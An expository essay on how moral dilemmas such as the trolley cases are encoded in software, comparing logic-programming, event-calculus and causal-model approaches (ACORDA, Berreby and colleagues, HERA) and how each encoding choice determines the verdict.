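# Formalising moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem for software

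## The trolley cases and what a program needs in order to judge them

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill several people, and someone can save them only by an act that kills somebody else. Philosophers use the cases to test moral principles against intuition, and psychologists use them to find out which principles ordinary people follow. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have also described the cases in a formal language, added a moral principle as a general rule, and had a program compute which acts are permissible. An act is permissible in this sense if the principle in use does not forbid it, so a permissible act need not be required or even be the best one available.

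An encoding is the complete formal description of a case: the facts, the acts open to the agent, their effects, and any moral labels the programmer attaches, such as counting a death as a harm. The programmer has to specify much that a story can leave to the reader, and some choices that look routine determine the verdict.

### Six cases

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the first trolley case, which involved a tram, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Both men would trade one life for five, yet most people approve of the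 steering and are appalled by the framing. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few as he can. The judge, however, would have to injure an innocent person to help the hostages.

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander next to a switch instead of the driver. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so if killing one is worse than letting five die, he may not touch the switch. Thomson thought that he may, and rejected this explanation, which was Philippa Foot's. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later article on her work, she stopped believing that she had been right to reject it. So even the case that most people find easy has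 no settled answer among the philosophers who defined it.

Programmers mostly work from standardised versions of the trolley cases. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, an early attempt by Pereira and Saptawijaya to write the problem as a logic program, uses six. In each, a trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time because the banks are too steep, and the agent can either act, killing one man, or refrain.

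In Switch, the agent can turn the trolley onto a parallel side track where a man is standing with his back turned. In Footbridge, the agent stands on a bridge over the track next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley, and can push him into its path. In Loop, the agent can turn the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the main one. A man is standing on the side track, and hitting him slows the trolley enough for the five to escape. If he were not there, the trolley would come round and hit them.

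Thomson devised the original loop case to challenge the idea that the bystander may turn the trolley because he does not use his victim. A surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient to supply organs to five others does use him, because without that patient the surgeon can save nobody. The bystander in Switch can save the five even if the side track is empty. But in the loop the agent needs the man on the track to stop the trolley, just as the surgeon needs the patient, and Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. In her version, though not in the wording that programmers use, the bodies of the five would also have stopped the trolley before it reached the one if it had gone straight on.

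The other three cases vary one element at a time. Man-in-front is Loop with a heavy object on the side track and the man standing in front of it, so the object would stop the trolley even if he weren't there. Drop Man replaces the push in Footbridge with a switch that drops the man into the trolley's path. In Collapse Bridge, a switch brings down the footbridge. The wreckage stops the trolley, and a man who happens to be standing on the bridge dies.

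### How people judge them

The best-known figures come from *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, in which Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put the cases to about 5,000 website visitors between September 2003 and January 2004. Each visitor read several scenarios and answered whether the act was morally permissible. The main analysis used only the first scenario each person saw, so that earlier cases couldn't influence the answers. Of those who saw Switch first, 89% judged the act permissible, compared with 11% of those who saw Footbridge first.

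That gap is very large, but Switch and Footbridge differ in several ways at once. Pushing a man involves physical contact and exposes him to a new threat, whereas the switch redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore used Loop and Man-in-front to test whether it matters that the death helps to save the five. In both, the agent throws a switch and the trolley hits a man. (The published texts also differ slightly, because the driver faints in only one of them.) Of the respondents, 56% judged Loop permissible and 72% judged Man-in-front permissible. The difference is statistically significant and appeared in every demographic group large enough to test, but it is only 16 points, compared with 78 between Switch and Footbridge.

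The other standard source is John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007), which proposes to study moral knowledge with concepts borrowed from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Pereira and Saptawijaya drew on it for the answers their program should return.

| Case | What saves the five | Expected verdict in Pereira and Saptawijaya | Judged permissible in Hauser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley leaves the main track | Permissible | 89% |
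| Footbridge | The man's body | Impermissible | 11% |
| Loop | The man's body | Impermissible | 56% |
| Man-in-front | A heavy object | Permissible | 72% |
| Drop Man | The man's body | Impermissible | No figure |
| Collapse Bridge | The falling bridge | Permissible | No figure |

The column allows only two values, so the row for Loop cannot show that people split nearly in half. The value given there also contradicts the small majority that Hauser and colleagues found.

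A much larger survey found the same order for the three main cases but different percentages. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people through a popular website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. An earlier project in 19 countries, which Awad and colleagues review, gave weaker support for the difference between Switch and Loop, since people preferred acting in Switch by a statistically significant margin in only 11 of those countries.

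Half the respondents would push the man, far more than the earlier 11%, but the question had changed from whether an act is permissible to what the man in the picture should do. The sample was also self-selected, and an estimated third of it was young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of Footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. Anyone who wants a program to reproduce human judgments about Footbridge therefore has to decide which people's judgments to use and which question those people should answer.

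Asking people for their reasons doesn't help much. Hauser and colleagues examined the explanations of 597 people who had permitted Switch and forbidden Footbridge. They set aside 267 that were blank or added assumptions, for example that a man's body cannot stop a train or that the five would hear it coming. Of the remaining 330 respondents, 70% could not name a factual difference between the two cases that would account for their answers. The researcher therefore has to supply the principle behind the verdicts, if there is one. It is also unclear how many respondents were judging the case as written.

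### Double effect and triple effect

The principle that researchers most often propose is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. It concerns acts that have both a good and a bad effect, and the usual statement sets four conditions for such an act to be permissible:

1. The act is not wrong in itself, apart from its effects.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one, though he may foresee it.
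3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about.
4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify accepting the bad one.

The switch case passes because the man's death does nothing to save the five, and five lives outweigh one. The footbridge case fails the third condition and therefore the second, because under the doctrine anyone who intends an end also intends the means they choose to achieve it. Short versions of the doctrine in the psychological literature usually combine the second and third conditions and omit the first.

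Foot shows why the fourth condition is needed with the example of merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous. They don't aim at anyone's death and would be happy if every customer survived, but they are still murderers, because earning a living is not nearly a sufficient reason to sell it. She also saw that the third condition depends on how finely one divides events. Explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a stuck fat man might claim that they only meant to blast him out of the opening, and that his death was a side effect of the dynamite. Nobody would accept this, but it is hard to say exactly why.

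Loop has the same structure as Footbridge on this analysis, so double effect forbids it. That agrees with the 44% who judged Loop impermissible, but not with the 56% who judged it permissible. It also conflicts with the view of most moral philosophers, according to the philosopher Michael Otsuka, whom Pereira and Saptawijaya cite. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a refinement called the doctrine of triple effect. It distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm, which stays forbidden, from acting *because* a harm will occur, which may be allowed.

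Under triple effect, the agent in Loop turns the trolley to get it away from the five. The loop would carry it back to them, but the man on the track will stop it. The agent therefore turns the trolley because it will hit the man, and would not turn it otherwise, but hitting him is not the goal. Pereira and Saptawijaya contrast this with a loop that is empty at the start, where the agent turns the trolley and then pushes a man onto the track. Triple effect forbids the push because its only purpose is to get him hit. The distinction between "because" and "in order to" may mark a real difference in the agent's mind, or it may only be a convenient redescription. A programmer who adopts the doctrine has to represent that distinction in the encoding.

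### Hard choices and strict dilemmas

People call all these cases dilemmas, but the word also has a narrower sense. In a strict dilemma, an agent ought to do each of two acts but cannot do both. Under double effect, Switch is a hard choice but not a strict dilemma, because the doctrine permits turning the trolley without requiring it, so an agent who does nothing breaks no rule of the doctrine. Everyone Thomson asked about the tram driver said that he may turn, but only some said that he must.

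Foot's reading of the driver case comes closer to the strict kind. The driver has a duty to avoid injuring the five and a duty to avoid injuring the one, and he cannot fulfil both. Foot resolves the conflict by having him do the least injury he can. Philosophers disagree about whether every conflict of duties can be resolved, but a program needs a policy for such conflicts either way, because if its rules forbid both acts, it has no permissible act to return.

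### The parts of a formalisation

Any formalisation of these cases has six parts: facts, available acts, effects, a principle, a reasoner and a verdict. For Switch, the facts are that the trolley is rolling towards five people who cannot leave, that one man is on the side track, and that the switch works. The available acts are throwing the switch and refraining. The program evaluates only these two, although some respondents in Hauser and colleagues' study brought up a third option, such as sacrificing oneself. The effects are rules that connect each act to its consequences. The principle determines the verdict on each act from all of this, and the reasoner is the software that derives or calculates that verdict.

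A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules from which a solver draws conclusions. One rule might be that the man dies if he is on the side track and the trolley goes there, and another that the trolley goes there if the agent throws the switch. In Pereira and Saptawijaya's system, the acts are hypotheses. The solver assumes that the agent throws the switch and derives the consequences, then does the same for merely watching. It then uses the moral rules to discard or rank the resulting scenarios. Logic programs of this kind treat a statement as false unless something in the program makes it true. This makes exceptions easy to write, but it also means that a fact the programmer forgot counts as false, with no warning.

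A causal model consists of variables and structural equations, which fix the value of each variable from its causes. Let T be 1 if the agent throws the switch and 0 if not, and let P be 1 if the man is on the side track. D is 1 if he dies, and F is 1 if the five die. Then:

- Switch: D = T × P and F = 1 − T
- Loop: D = T × P and F = 1 − (T × P)

When the man is on the track and the switch is thrown, he dies and the five live in both models. If P is set to 0, removing the man, and the switch is still thrown, the five live in Switch but die in Loop. This difference is Thomson's point about the surgeon in a form that a machine can calculate, and it would not appear in a bare list of who dies under each act.

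A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. The simplest one here is minus the number of deaths, which gives −1 for acting and −5 for refraining in all six cases. A program that picks the action with the highest utility will therefore push the man off the footbridge as well as throw the switch. To separate the two cases, its programmer would have to make the number depend on how a death comes about.

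Double effect draws on all three formalisms. Its first condition is a rule about types of act, the third is a causal question, and the fourth compares magnitudes. The second concerns the agent's plan, which none of the formalisms includes unless someone adds it.

### Two aims

Pereira and Saptawijaya give two main reasons for building such programs. A working model may help cognitive scientists understand moral judgement and extract the principles people apply. Autonomous machines, in health care for example, will also need some way to make moral decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems with some ethical theory built in, found two similar motives in the field, though the scientific one was to understand ethical theory better.

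The two aims have different standards of success. A model of human judgement succeeds if its verdicts match people's, and Pereira and Saptawijaya define an appropriate decision as one that conforms to what the majority decides. Even for psychology, this is a weaker test than it seems, because different rules can give the same verdicts. A program will match the majority on Switch and Footbridge whether it forbids harm as a means, physical contact or the introduction of a new threat. On Loop, a program that returns "impermissible" agrees with the expected verdict in the table but disagrees with 56% of Hauser and colleagues' respondents.

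Agreement with the majority is not enough for guiding a machine, because the majority may be wrong. Hauser and colleagues also stress that they studied judgement and not behaviour, so a match does not show that the program acts as people would. Nor does a machine's good performance show that it models human judgement. A vehicle that avoids collisions by slowing down early may be an excellent machine, but a psychologist could learn nothing about double effect from its record.

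The stories also assume a certainty that no machine has. Foot pointed out that a real driver could hardly ever be sure that the man on the narrow track would die, since he might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on. Thomson warned that the bystander runs a moral risk, because the five might be gangsters in workmen's clothes who have tied the one man to the other track, hoping somebody will turn the trolley onto him. An encoding of Switch excludes both possibilities by leaving them out, but a machine on a real track would have to check whether either was true.

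## Describing the scene: facts, events and moral labels

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their six trolley cases in a system called ACORDA. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) objected that an ACORDA program already contains the moral answer when it starts. They wrote an alternative that describes the scene without moral terms. Both programs permit the act in Switch and forbid it in Footbridge, so judging the objection requires reading the programs' clauses rather than comparing their outputs.

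### Switch and Footbridge in ACORDA

The program for Switch begins with three facts: there is a side track, John is on it, and John is human. It then lists the candidate acts as hypotheses. The agent can watch in every case, and can throw the switch if there is a side track. A further declaration prevents the agent from doing both.

Rules then lead from each act to an ending. If the agent watches, the trolley goes straight and the ending is `end(die(5))`. If he throws the switch, the trolley turns and any human on the side track dies. One more clause supplies the ending:

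`end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N).`

The arrow means "if", and `ni_kill` marks an unintentional killing. In words, if the trolley turns and N people die, the five survive and the N deaths are unintended.

In Footbridge, John stands near the agent, and he is human and heavy. Shoving him puts him on the track, a heavy thing on the track stops the trolley, and a human on the track dies. The ending comes from this clause:

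`end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).`

Here `i_kill` marks an intentional killing. A matching clause replaces `human(X)` with `inanimate_object(X)` and gives the label `ni_kill`. Pereira and Saptawijaya needed this clause because they also tried versions with a rock on the bridge, which the agent can push without killing anyone.

A constraint and a preference together encode double effect. The constraint discards every scenario whose ending has the label `i_kill`. The preference then compares the remaining scenarios by number of deaths. It drops watching if another scenario leads to fewer deaths, and it drops acting if acting would lead to at least as many deaths as watching. A separate constraint discards any scenario that reaches no ending.

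| Case | Condition that sets the label on acting | Label | Acts left after the constraint | Act left after the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley turns and someone dies | `ni_kill` | Switch, watch | Switch |
| Footbridge | A human stops the trolley | `i_kill` | Watch | Watch |
| Loop | A human slows the trolley | `i_kill` | Watch | Watch |
| Man-in-front | An object slows the trolley | `ni_kill` | Switch, watch | Switch |
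| Drop Man | A human stops the trolley | `i_kill` | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | An object stops the trolley | `ni_kill` | Switch, watch | Switch |

In the rows for Footbridge and Loop, the man is the only thing available to stop the trolley. When Pereira and Saptawijaya ran those two cases with a rock as an alternative, the program used the rock.

All six results match the verdicts that Pereira and Saptawijaya expected. However, the last column shows which acts remain after the preference is applied, whereas people in the experiments judged whether an act was permissible. In Switch, throwing the switch and watching both satisfy the constraint, so both are permissible, as double effect implies. The preference then eliminates watching because five deaths are worse than one. Anyone who reads only the final output will conclude that the agent has to throw the switch.

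The preference rule also didn't work for every version. In one version of Footbridge, either John or a rock is next to the agent, and the solver returns scenarios of both kinds. The general rule compares all of these scenarios with one another, so shoving the rock in one would eliminate watching in another where the agent is next to John and has no rock to push. For this version, Pereira and Saptawijaya used a different rule, which drops watching only if there is a rock to push and doesn't count deaths.

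### Does the programmer supply the answer?

Berreby and colleagues object that the clauses in this design declare a killing intentional or unintentional, while nothing in the program works out what makes it so. The conditions in the Footbridge clause (a human, a stopped trolley, some deaths) could also describe an accident. They also object that each new case needs a new program, even when it shares most features with an old one, and that the program keeps no record of which event led to which, so it gives no basis for judging what the agent is responsible for.

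The complaint about labels is only partly right. In five of the six cases the program derives the label from the facts, using the same pair of clauses with small changes of wording. The programmer states who is human, what is heavy and where everything is, and the label follows from whether the thing that stops the trolley is human. This is a crude theory of what it is to use someone as a means, but it separates Loop from Man-in-front without anyone writing the answer in. Berreby and colleagues reproduce the clause for humans but omit the matching clause for inanimate objects, which makes the label look more arbitrary than it is.

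Switch is the exception because nothing stops the trolley there, so neither clause of the pair applies. If the program contained only that pair, throwing the switch would reach no ending and the constraint against scenarios without endings would discard it, leaving watching as the only act. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoided this by writing the special clause quoted above, which attaches the innocent label directly to any death that follows when the trolley turns. But that description also fits Loop, where the trolley turns and a man dies. If a programmer replaced the pair in the Loop program with this clause, the program would permit turning the trolley. So the charge holds for these two cases, where the verdict depends on which clause the programmer thought appropriate.

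Adding plausible facts can also change the derived labels. In Man-in-front, the program's facts place a heavy rock on the side track and a man called Jack in front of it. No fact states that Jack himself is on the side track or that he is heavy. A careful programmer might add both, since the first is plainly true in the story and the second looks harmless. The program would then derive that Jack is human and slows the trolley, and therefore that his death is an intentional killing. The verdict would change from permissible to impermissible, although the rock would have saved the five without him.

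Inconsistent names can change a program's result. In one version of Loop, the printed clauses call the good outcome `save(5)`, but the constraint refers to `save_men`. If the program were run exactly as printed, the constraint would match nothing and so would not exclude the killing. The reported results do exclude it, so the mismatch is probably a slip in the article, but a solver would give no warning of it.

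In the later *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledge that the ACORDA programs treated each case individually. They replace the label with a test of whether the five would have died without the harm. Their new example shows another way a description can decide the outcome. In it, fog prevents the agent from seeing that the side track loops. The program has a rule that the side track is straight if there is fog, so it permits the agent to turn the trolley until the fog lifts. The track itself does not change, so the program represents the agent's belief about the track as if it were a fact.

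### A scene without moral terms

Berreby and colleagues wrote their program in the event calculus. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026) describes the notation's three basic concepts: events, points in time, and fluents, which are properties of the world that can change. Events start and end fluents. The program runs in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the solver returns every consistent set of conclusions that the rules support. For this program, each set is a complete history of what happens on the tracks.

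Switch and Footbridge share a single scene. The trolley starts on section 0 of the main track. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker is on a bridge. The agent can do two things at the start, and two further events happen automatically whenever their preconditions hold:

- *Switch* moves the trolley from section 0 of the main track to section 0 of the side track.
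- *Push* moves the onlooker from the bridge onto a section of track.
- *Run* moves the trolley one section further along.
- *Crash* happens when the trolley and a group of people are on the same section. The people die and the trolley goes no further, because a crash takes priority over a run.

Consequence is one of two general relations that connect these events, and it covers only what actually happened. A fluent is a consequence of the event that started it, and an event is a consequence of each fluent that had to hold for it to occur. These links form chains, so the crash is a consequence of the push because the push put the onlooker on the track and the crash required somebody there.

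Berreby and colleagues define consequence in this way because the simpler but-for test fails when there is a backup cause. Under that test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In their example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. Her throw does count as a cause under the definition by consequence, which depends only on the throw that took place.

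Prevention concerns something that did not happen, so it needs a different definition. One event prevents a second if it ends a fluent on the path that would have led to the second event, all the other preconditions of the second event hold, and the second event never occurs. Under the last condition, an agent who blocks one path to a person's death has not prevented the death if the person dies by another route.

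The moral layer treats some fluents as rights and labels an event undesirable if it ends a right. With life as a right, every crash is undesirable. The program then forbids an act that is undesirable in itself, as the first condition of double effect requires. Four rules cover harm used as a means, because a good effect can be a desirable event that the agent brings about or an undesirable one that he prevents, and a bad effect can likewise take two forms. The rule relevant to the trolley problem forbids an act that leads to an undesirable event which in turn prevents another. To test proportionality, the program compares the number of people in the bad event with the number in the good one.

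The solver produces these histories:

| Time | If the agent switches | If the agent pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The switch sends the trolley to side section 0; a run also sends it to main section 1 | The onlooker lands on main section 2; the trolley runs to main section 1 |
| 1 | The trolley runs to side section 1 | The trolley runs to main section 2 |
| 2 | The trolley runs to side section 2 | The trolley hits the onlooker and stops |
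| 3 | The trolley runs to side section 3 | |
| 4 | The trolley hits the one person and stops | |
| What prevents the crash with the five | The switch | The crash with the onlooker |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

Both verdicts depend on the row on prevention. When the agent switches, the five are already safe at time 0, so the death at time 4 prevents nothing. When he pushes, an undesirable crash keeps the trolley from hitting the five, so the rule against harmful means applies. The program normally uses a rule that discards any history containing a forbidden act, and Berreby and colleagues had to disable it to obtain the history of the push.

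In the history of the switch, two events at time 0 together put the trolley on both tracks at time 1. The solver's output marks the next run along the main track as overtaken, meaning that an event with higher priority displaced it. But the printed rules only rank crashes above runs. The working program must have contained at least one more priority, which ranks running along the side track above running along the main one. Without it, the trolley would continue down both tracks and kill all six people.

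### Testing the event-calculus program

No clause in this program labels a killing as intentional. The program derives its verdict on pushing from the layout of the tracks and the effects of a crash, which is a real advance over ACORDA. Berreby and colleagues ran only Switch and Footbridge, but their rules also give a verdict on Loop. If a programmer joins the end of the side track to the main track ahead of the five, the crash with the one man happens on a track that leads to them and prevents their deaths. The program therefore forbids throwing the switch, without anyone having to change a label.

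The man-in-front case is harder for this encoding because any crash stops the trolley, however light the person it hits, and the program has no counterpart to ACORDA's `heavy`. If a man stands in front of a rock on the looping track, the trolley hits him and stops, the rock plays no part, and his death counts as what saved the five. The program would therefore forbid an act that most people in the experiments permitted. To permit it, the programmer would have to rewrite the crash so that the trolley carries on through people and stops at rocks. The verdict would then depend on a decision about physics, where in ACORDA it depended on the label `ni_kill`, and that decision would be harder to spot than the label.

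A similar problem affects the boundary between an act and its effects. The first condition of double effect is that the act is not wrong in itself, and whether an act meets it depends on which effects the programmer builds into the act. In Berreby and colleagues' program, a push only changes where somebody is, so it meets the condition. They argue that pushing alone is not wrong, whereas lying and stealing are. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes encodings that instead make killing the man on the side track a built-in effect of pulling the lever. The pull then counts as bad in itself, much like shooting him, and the program rules it out before checking the other conditions. Sarmiento and colleagues conclude that the acts should affect only the movement of the trolley, and that the program should work out the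 deaths from there.

They also criticise programs that compare the world before and after an act and attribute every difference to the agent. Suppose a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley changes course. Such a program would attribute that death to the person at the switch.

The way an event is encoded can determine whether a moral label seems justified. *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality* (Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues, 2018) encodes Switch, Footbridge and Loop with two people on the main track instead of five. In Switch, the agent changes the switch, the trolley rolls downhill, and a separate event kills the man. In Footbridge, throwing the man down produces a dead body at once, before the trolley has moved. A hand-written fact then labels this act an intentional direct killing. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues justify the label by pointing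 out that the death is a direct effect of the act, but it is direct only because they encoded the act that way. If they had put the man on the track alive and left the trolley to kill him, as in Switch, the justification would no longer hold. They describe their examples as hand-crafted.

The Dresden program lists doing nothing among the options, but the choice rule in Berreby and colleagues' program makes the agent perform exactly one of two acts, pushing a man off a bridge or switching. So when their solver returns switching as the only permissible act, it has not compared switching with doing nothing.

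Leaving out the option of doing nothing causes a problem if we swap the numbers, putting five people on the side track and one on the main track. Berreby and colleagues report that switching then becomes impermissible, as it should. Pushing remains impermissible because it uses the onlooker to stop the trolley. The solver has no act left and returns no answer, although anyone in that position could simply leave the switch alone. ACORDA avoids this problem because watching is always one of its hypotheses. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), which presents a later version, lets the agent perform no act. It also treats an omission as an event with its own consequences, so a program can assign responsibility to someone who fails to rescue a drowning child.

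The 2015 program also does not represent intention explicitly. It merges double effect's conditions on intention and on means, on the ground that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. The converse does not hold. A man who throws the switch because he hates the person on the side track intends the death, even though the death is not a means to saving the five. The program gives him the same verdict as someone who throws it with regret. Berreby and colleagues concede that the two conditions would differ if a program represented intentions explicitly, and they leave that to future work. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, still treat the two as equivalent.

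The 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues measures harm by counting people, as ACORDA does, but the two programs disagree when the numbers are equal, such as when there is one person on each track. ACORDA rejects an act that would lead to at least as many deaths as watching, so the agent watches. Berreby and colleagues forbid an act only if the harm is greater than the good, so their program lets the agent kill one stranger to save another. The results differ because ACORDA's rule counts a tie against the act, and neither article discusses this case. The 2017 framework replaces the headcount with a product of three numbers: how many people an event affects, how much weight the programmer gives to those people, and how important the right or value at stake is.

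Both groups cite the psychological experiments in support of their results. The support is weakest for Loop, where people were divided and a match with a yes-or-no table doesn't show how much. ACORDA rejects Loop and Footbridge through the same constraint and cannot represent that one is a closer call than the other. Pereira and Saptawijaya also get the opposite verdict on Loop from ACORDA by replacing one definition with a version of triple effect.

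### Newer ways of writing the scene

In later work, the Paris group claims less about how far a description can do without moral terms. According to *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), each ethical principle needs some information about the domain beyond the factual account of events, and the framework specifies what that information is. The framework still uses moral labels, but keeps them separate from the factual account so that a reader can find and dispute them. This seems the most defensible version of what Berreby and colleagues set out to do in 2015.

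Some recent work leaves part of the description to language models. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, gives them Footbridge in ordinary English. The prompt states what will happen if the model does nothing, lists the two acts, and ranks avoiding direct physical harm to humans above minimising the number of humans harmed. This order resembles ACORDA's, which applies a constraint and then a count. But the prompt contains no equivalent of `i_kill`, so the model has to infer that pushing a man in front of a trolley is direct physical harm. The benchmark also scores a refusal to answer as a choice of the default outcome, in which five people die.

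In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model extracts dilemmas from four classical works and writes each one in logical notation as a premise and two duties. A solver then checks that, given the premise, the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The check rejects descriptions in which the duties don't conflict or one of them is impossible even on its own. A description that misrepresents the original passage can still pass, because the solver checks only the formulas.

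## Testing whether a death is a means or a side effect

Double effect lets an agent accept a death that accompanies a rescue, but not one that brings the rescue about. ACORDA distinguishes the two by checking whether a human or an object stops the trolley, while the 2015 event-calculus program checks which crash prevents the other. HERA, a software library for robots that have to assess their own options, uses a counterfactual test that removes the death from the model, lets everything else run, and computes whether the five still survive. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the library and its models. The test is easy to compute, but its result for Footbridge depends on how the programmer describes the moment of impact.

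### Causal agency models

HERA takes a causal agency model as input. The model lists the acts open to the agent and their possible consequences as true-or-false variables, with one structural equation for each consequence. It also records what the agent intends by each act and assigns a utility to each act and consequence. The agent performs exactly one act, and refraining is an act with its own variable.

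*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) adds background conditions, which hold or fail whatever the agent chooses. In its example, a reading lamp is on if someone presses the switch and the bulb isn't broken, and the person can read if the lamp is on. The equations must not be circular, so the program can compute the values in order, starting with the consequences that depend only on acts and background conditions.

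An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose the agent presses the switch, the bulb works, and an intervention makes "the light is on" false. The switch is still pressed, because pressing it doesn't depend on the light, but the person can no longer read.

Lindner and colleagues use interventions to define a but-for cause. If the agent has chosen option w in model M, then y is a but-for cause of φ if and only if:

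M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ  and  M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

⊨ means that the formula on its right is true in the situation on its left, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". M{¬y} is the model after an intervention that makes y false. So y is a but-for cause of φ if both hold and φ would not have held without y. HERA's version of double effect forbids an act if a consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of one with positive utility.

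One of Lindner and colleagues' cases fails this condition. A care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises, and becomes healthier. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health +5. Without the belief he would not exercise, so the belief is a means to his better health, and HERA forbids the lie.

### Switch, Loop and two encodings of Footbridge

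The published model of Switch gives the man's death a utility of −1, the deaths of the five −5, and their survival +5. Suppose the agent throws the switch and an intervention cancels the man's death. Whether the five survive depends only on the switch, so they still survive. The man's death is therefore a side effect, and HERA permits the act.

The same calculation works for Loop and Footbridge. As before, T stands for throwing the switch, P for the man's presence on the side track, D for his death and F for the deaths of the five. For Footbridge, S is 1 if the agent shoves the man, and H is 1 if the trolley hits him. The Switch row uses Lindner and colleagues' equations with P added, and the other rows apply their definition to equations of the same kind.

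| Case | Equations | Five after the act, with D set to 0 | The death is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | D = T × P; F = 1 − T | Survive | A side effect |
| Loop | D = T × P; F = 1 − D | Die | A means |
| Footbridge, first encoding | D = S; F = 1 − D | Die | A means |
| Footbridge, second encoding | H = S; D = H; F = 1 − H | Survive | A side effect |

In the first encoding of Footbridge, the man's death stops the trolley. In the second, the impact both kills him and stops the trolley. Both encodings give the same survivors and deaths whichever act the agent chooses, so comparing those outcomes can't distinguish them. They differ only when an intervention cancels the death but leaves the impact in place. In that case, the five die under the first encoding but survive under the second, because the impact still stops the trolley.

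The push also meets HERA's other conditions under the second encoding. Pushing has no negative utility of its own, the agent intends only the rescue, and the utilities add up to −1 + 5 = 4. So HERA permits pushing the man off the bridge. The second encoding is arguably the more accurate of the two, because the man's body stops the trolley by its mass and would do so even if he survived.

Loop has the same weakness. The five survive exactly when the agent turns the trolley and the man is there, so F = 1 − (T × P) describes the case just as well as F = 1 − D. But under the first equation, cancelling the man's death no longer harms the five, so his death becomes a side effect. HERA's test cancels only his death, whereas Thomson's removes the man himself, which means setting P to 0 and kills the five under either equation.

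One of HERA's published cases has the structure of the second encoding. An overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can throw the biggest passenger into the sea to save the other three. In Lindner and colleagues' equations, the three die if the boat sinks, and the boat sinks if nobody throws the big man out. No other outcome depends on whether he drowns, so HERA's double effect principle permits the crew to throw him overboard. Many readers would put this case closer to Footbridge than to Switch.

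Whether refraining counts as a cause also depends on how the equations are written. Lindner and colleagues write that the five die if the agent does *not throw the switch*, so refraining causes nothing and double effect doesn't apply to it. They could have written that the five die if he *refrains*. The same people would die in each case, since the agent always either throws the switch or refrains, never both. But refraining would then be a but-for cause of five deaths, and double effect would forbid it. Lindner and colleagues deliberately chose equations in which refraining can let harm happen but never directly causes it. This is a position on the difference between killing and letting die, which philosophers dispute.

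### The closeness problem

Philosophers knew about the trouble with Footbridge before the software existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists it among the criticisms of the doctrine as the problem of closeness. An agent can describe what he intends so narrowly that the description leaves out the harm. Foot's explorers are in effect using the second encoding when they claim that they only meant to blast the fat man out of the cave's opening. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the point with a bomber who attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale. Strictly speaking, the bomber only needs them to seem dead until the war is over, so their actual deaths would be a side effect.

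One reply is that the impact and the death are too close to count as two events. In a model, this means merging H and D into a single variable, which brings back the first encoding. But it is hard to find a rule for when to merge. People sometimes survive being hit by vehicles, so the two events are not identical. If near-certainty is enough, the programmer should also merge throwing the switch with killing the man on the side track, since in the story one is sure to lead to the other, and this would make Switch impermissible as well.

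Another reply is that the impact itself is a harm. Being struck by a trolley is bad for a man even if he survives, so H should have its own negative utility. Because the impact is a but-for cause of the rescue, HERA then forbids the push. Most people want this verdict, but the same reasoning can fail badly in other cases.

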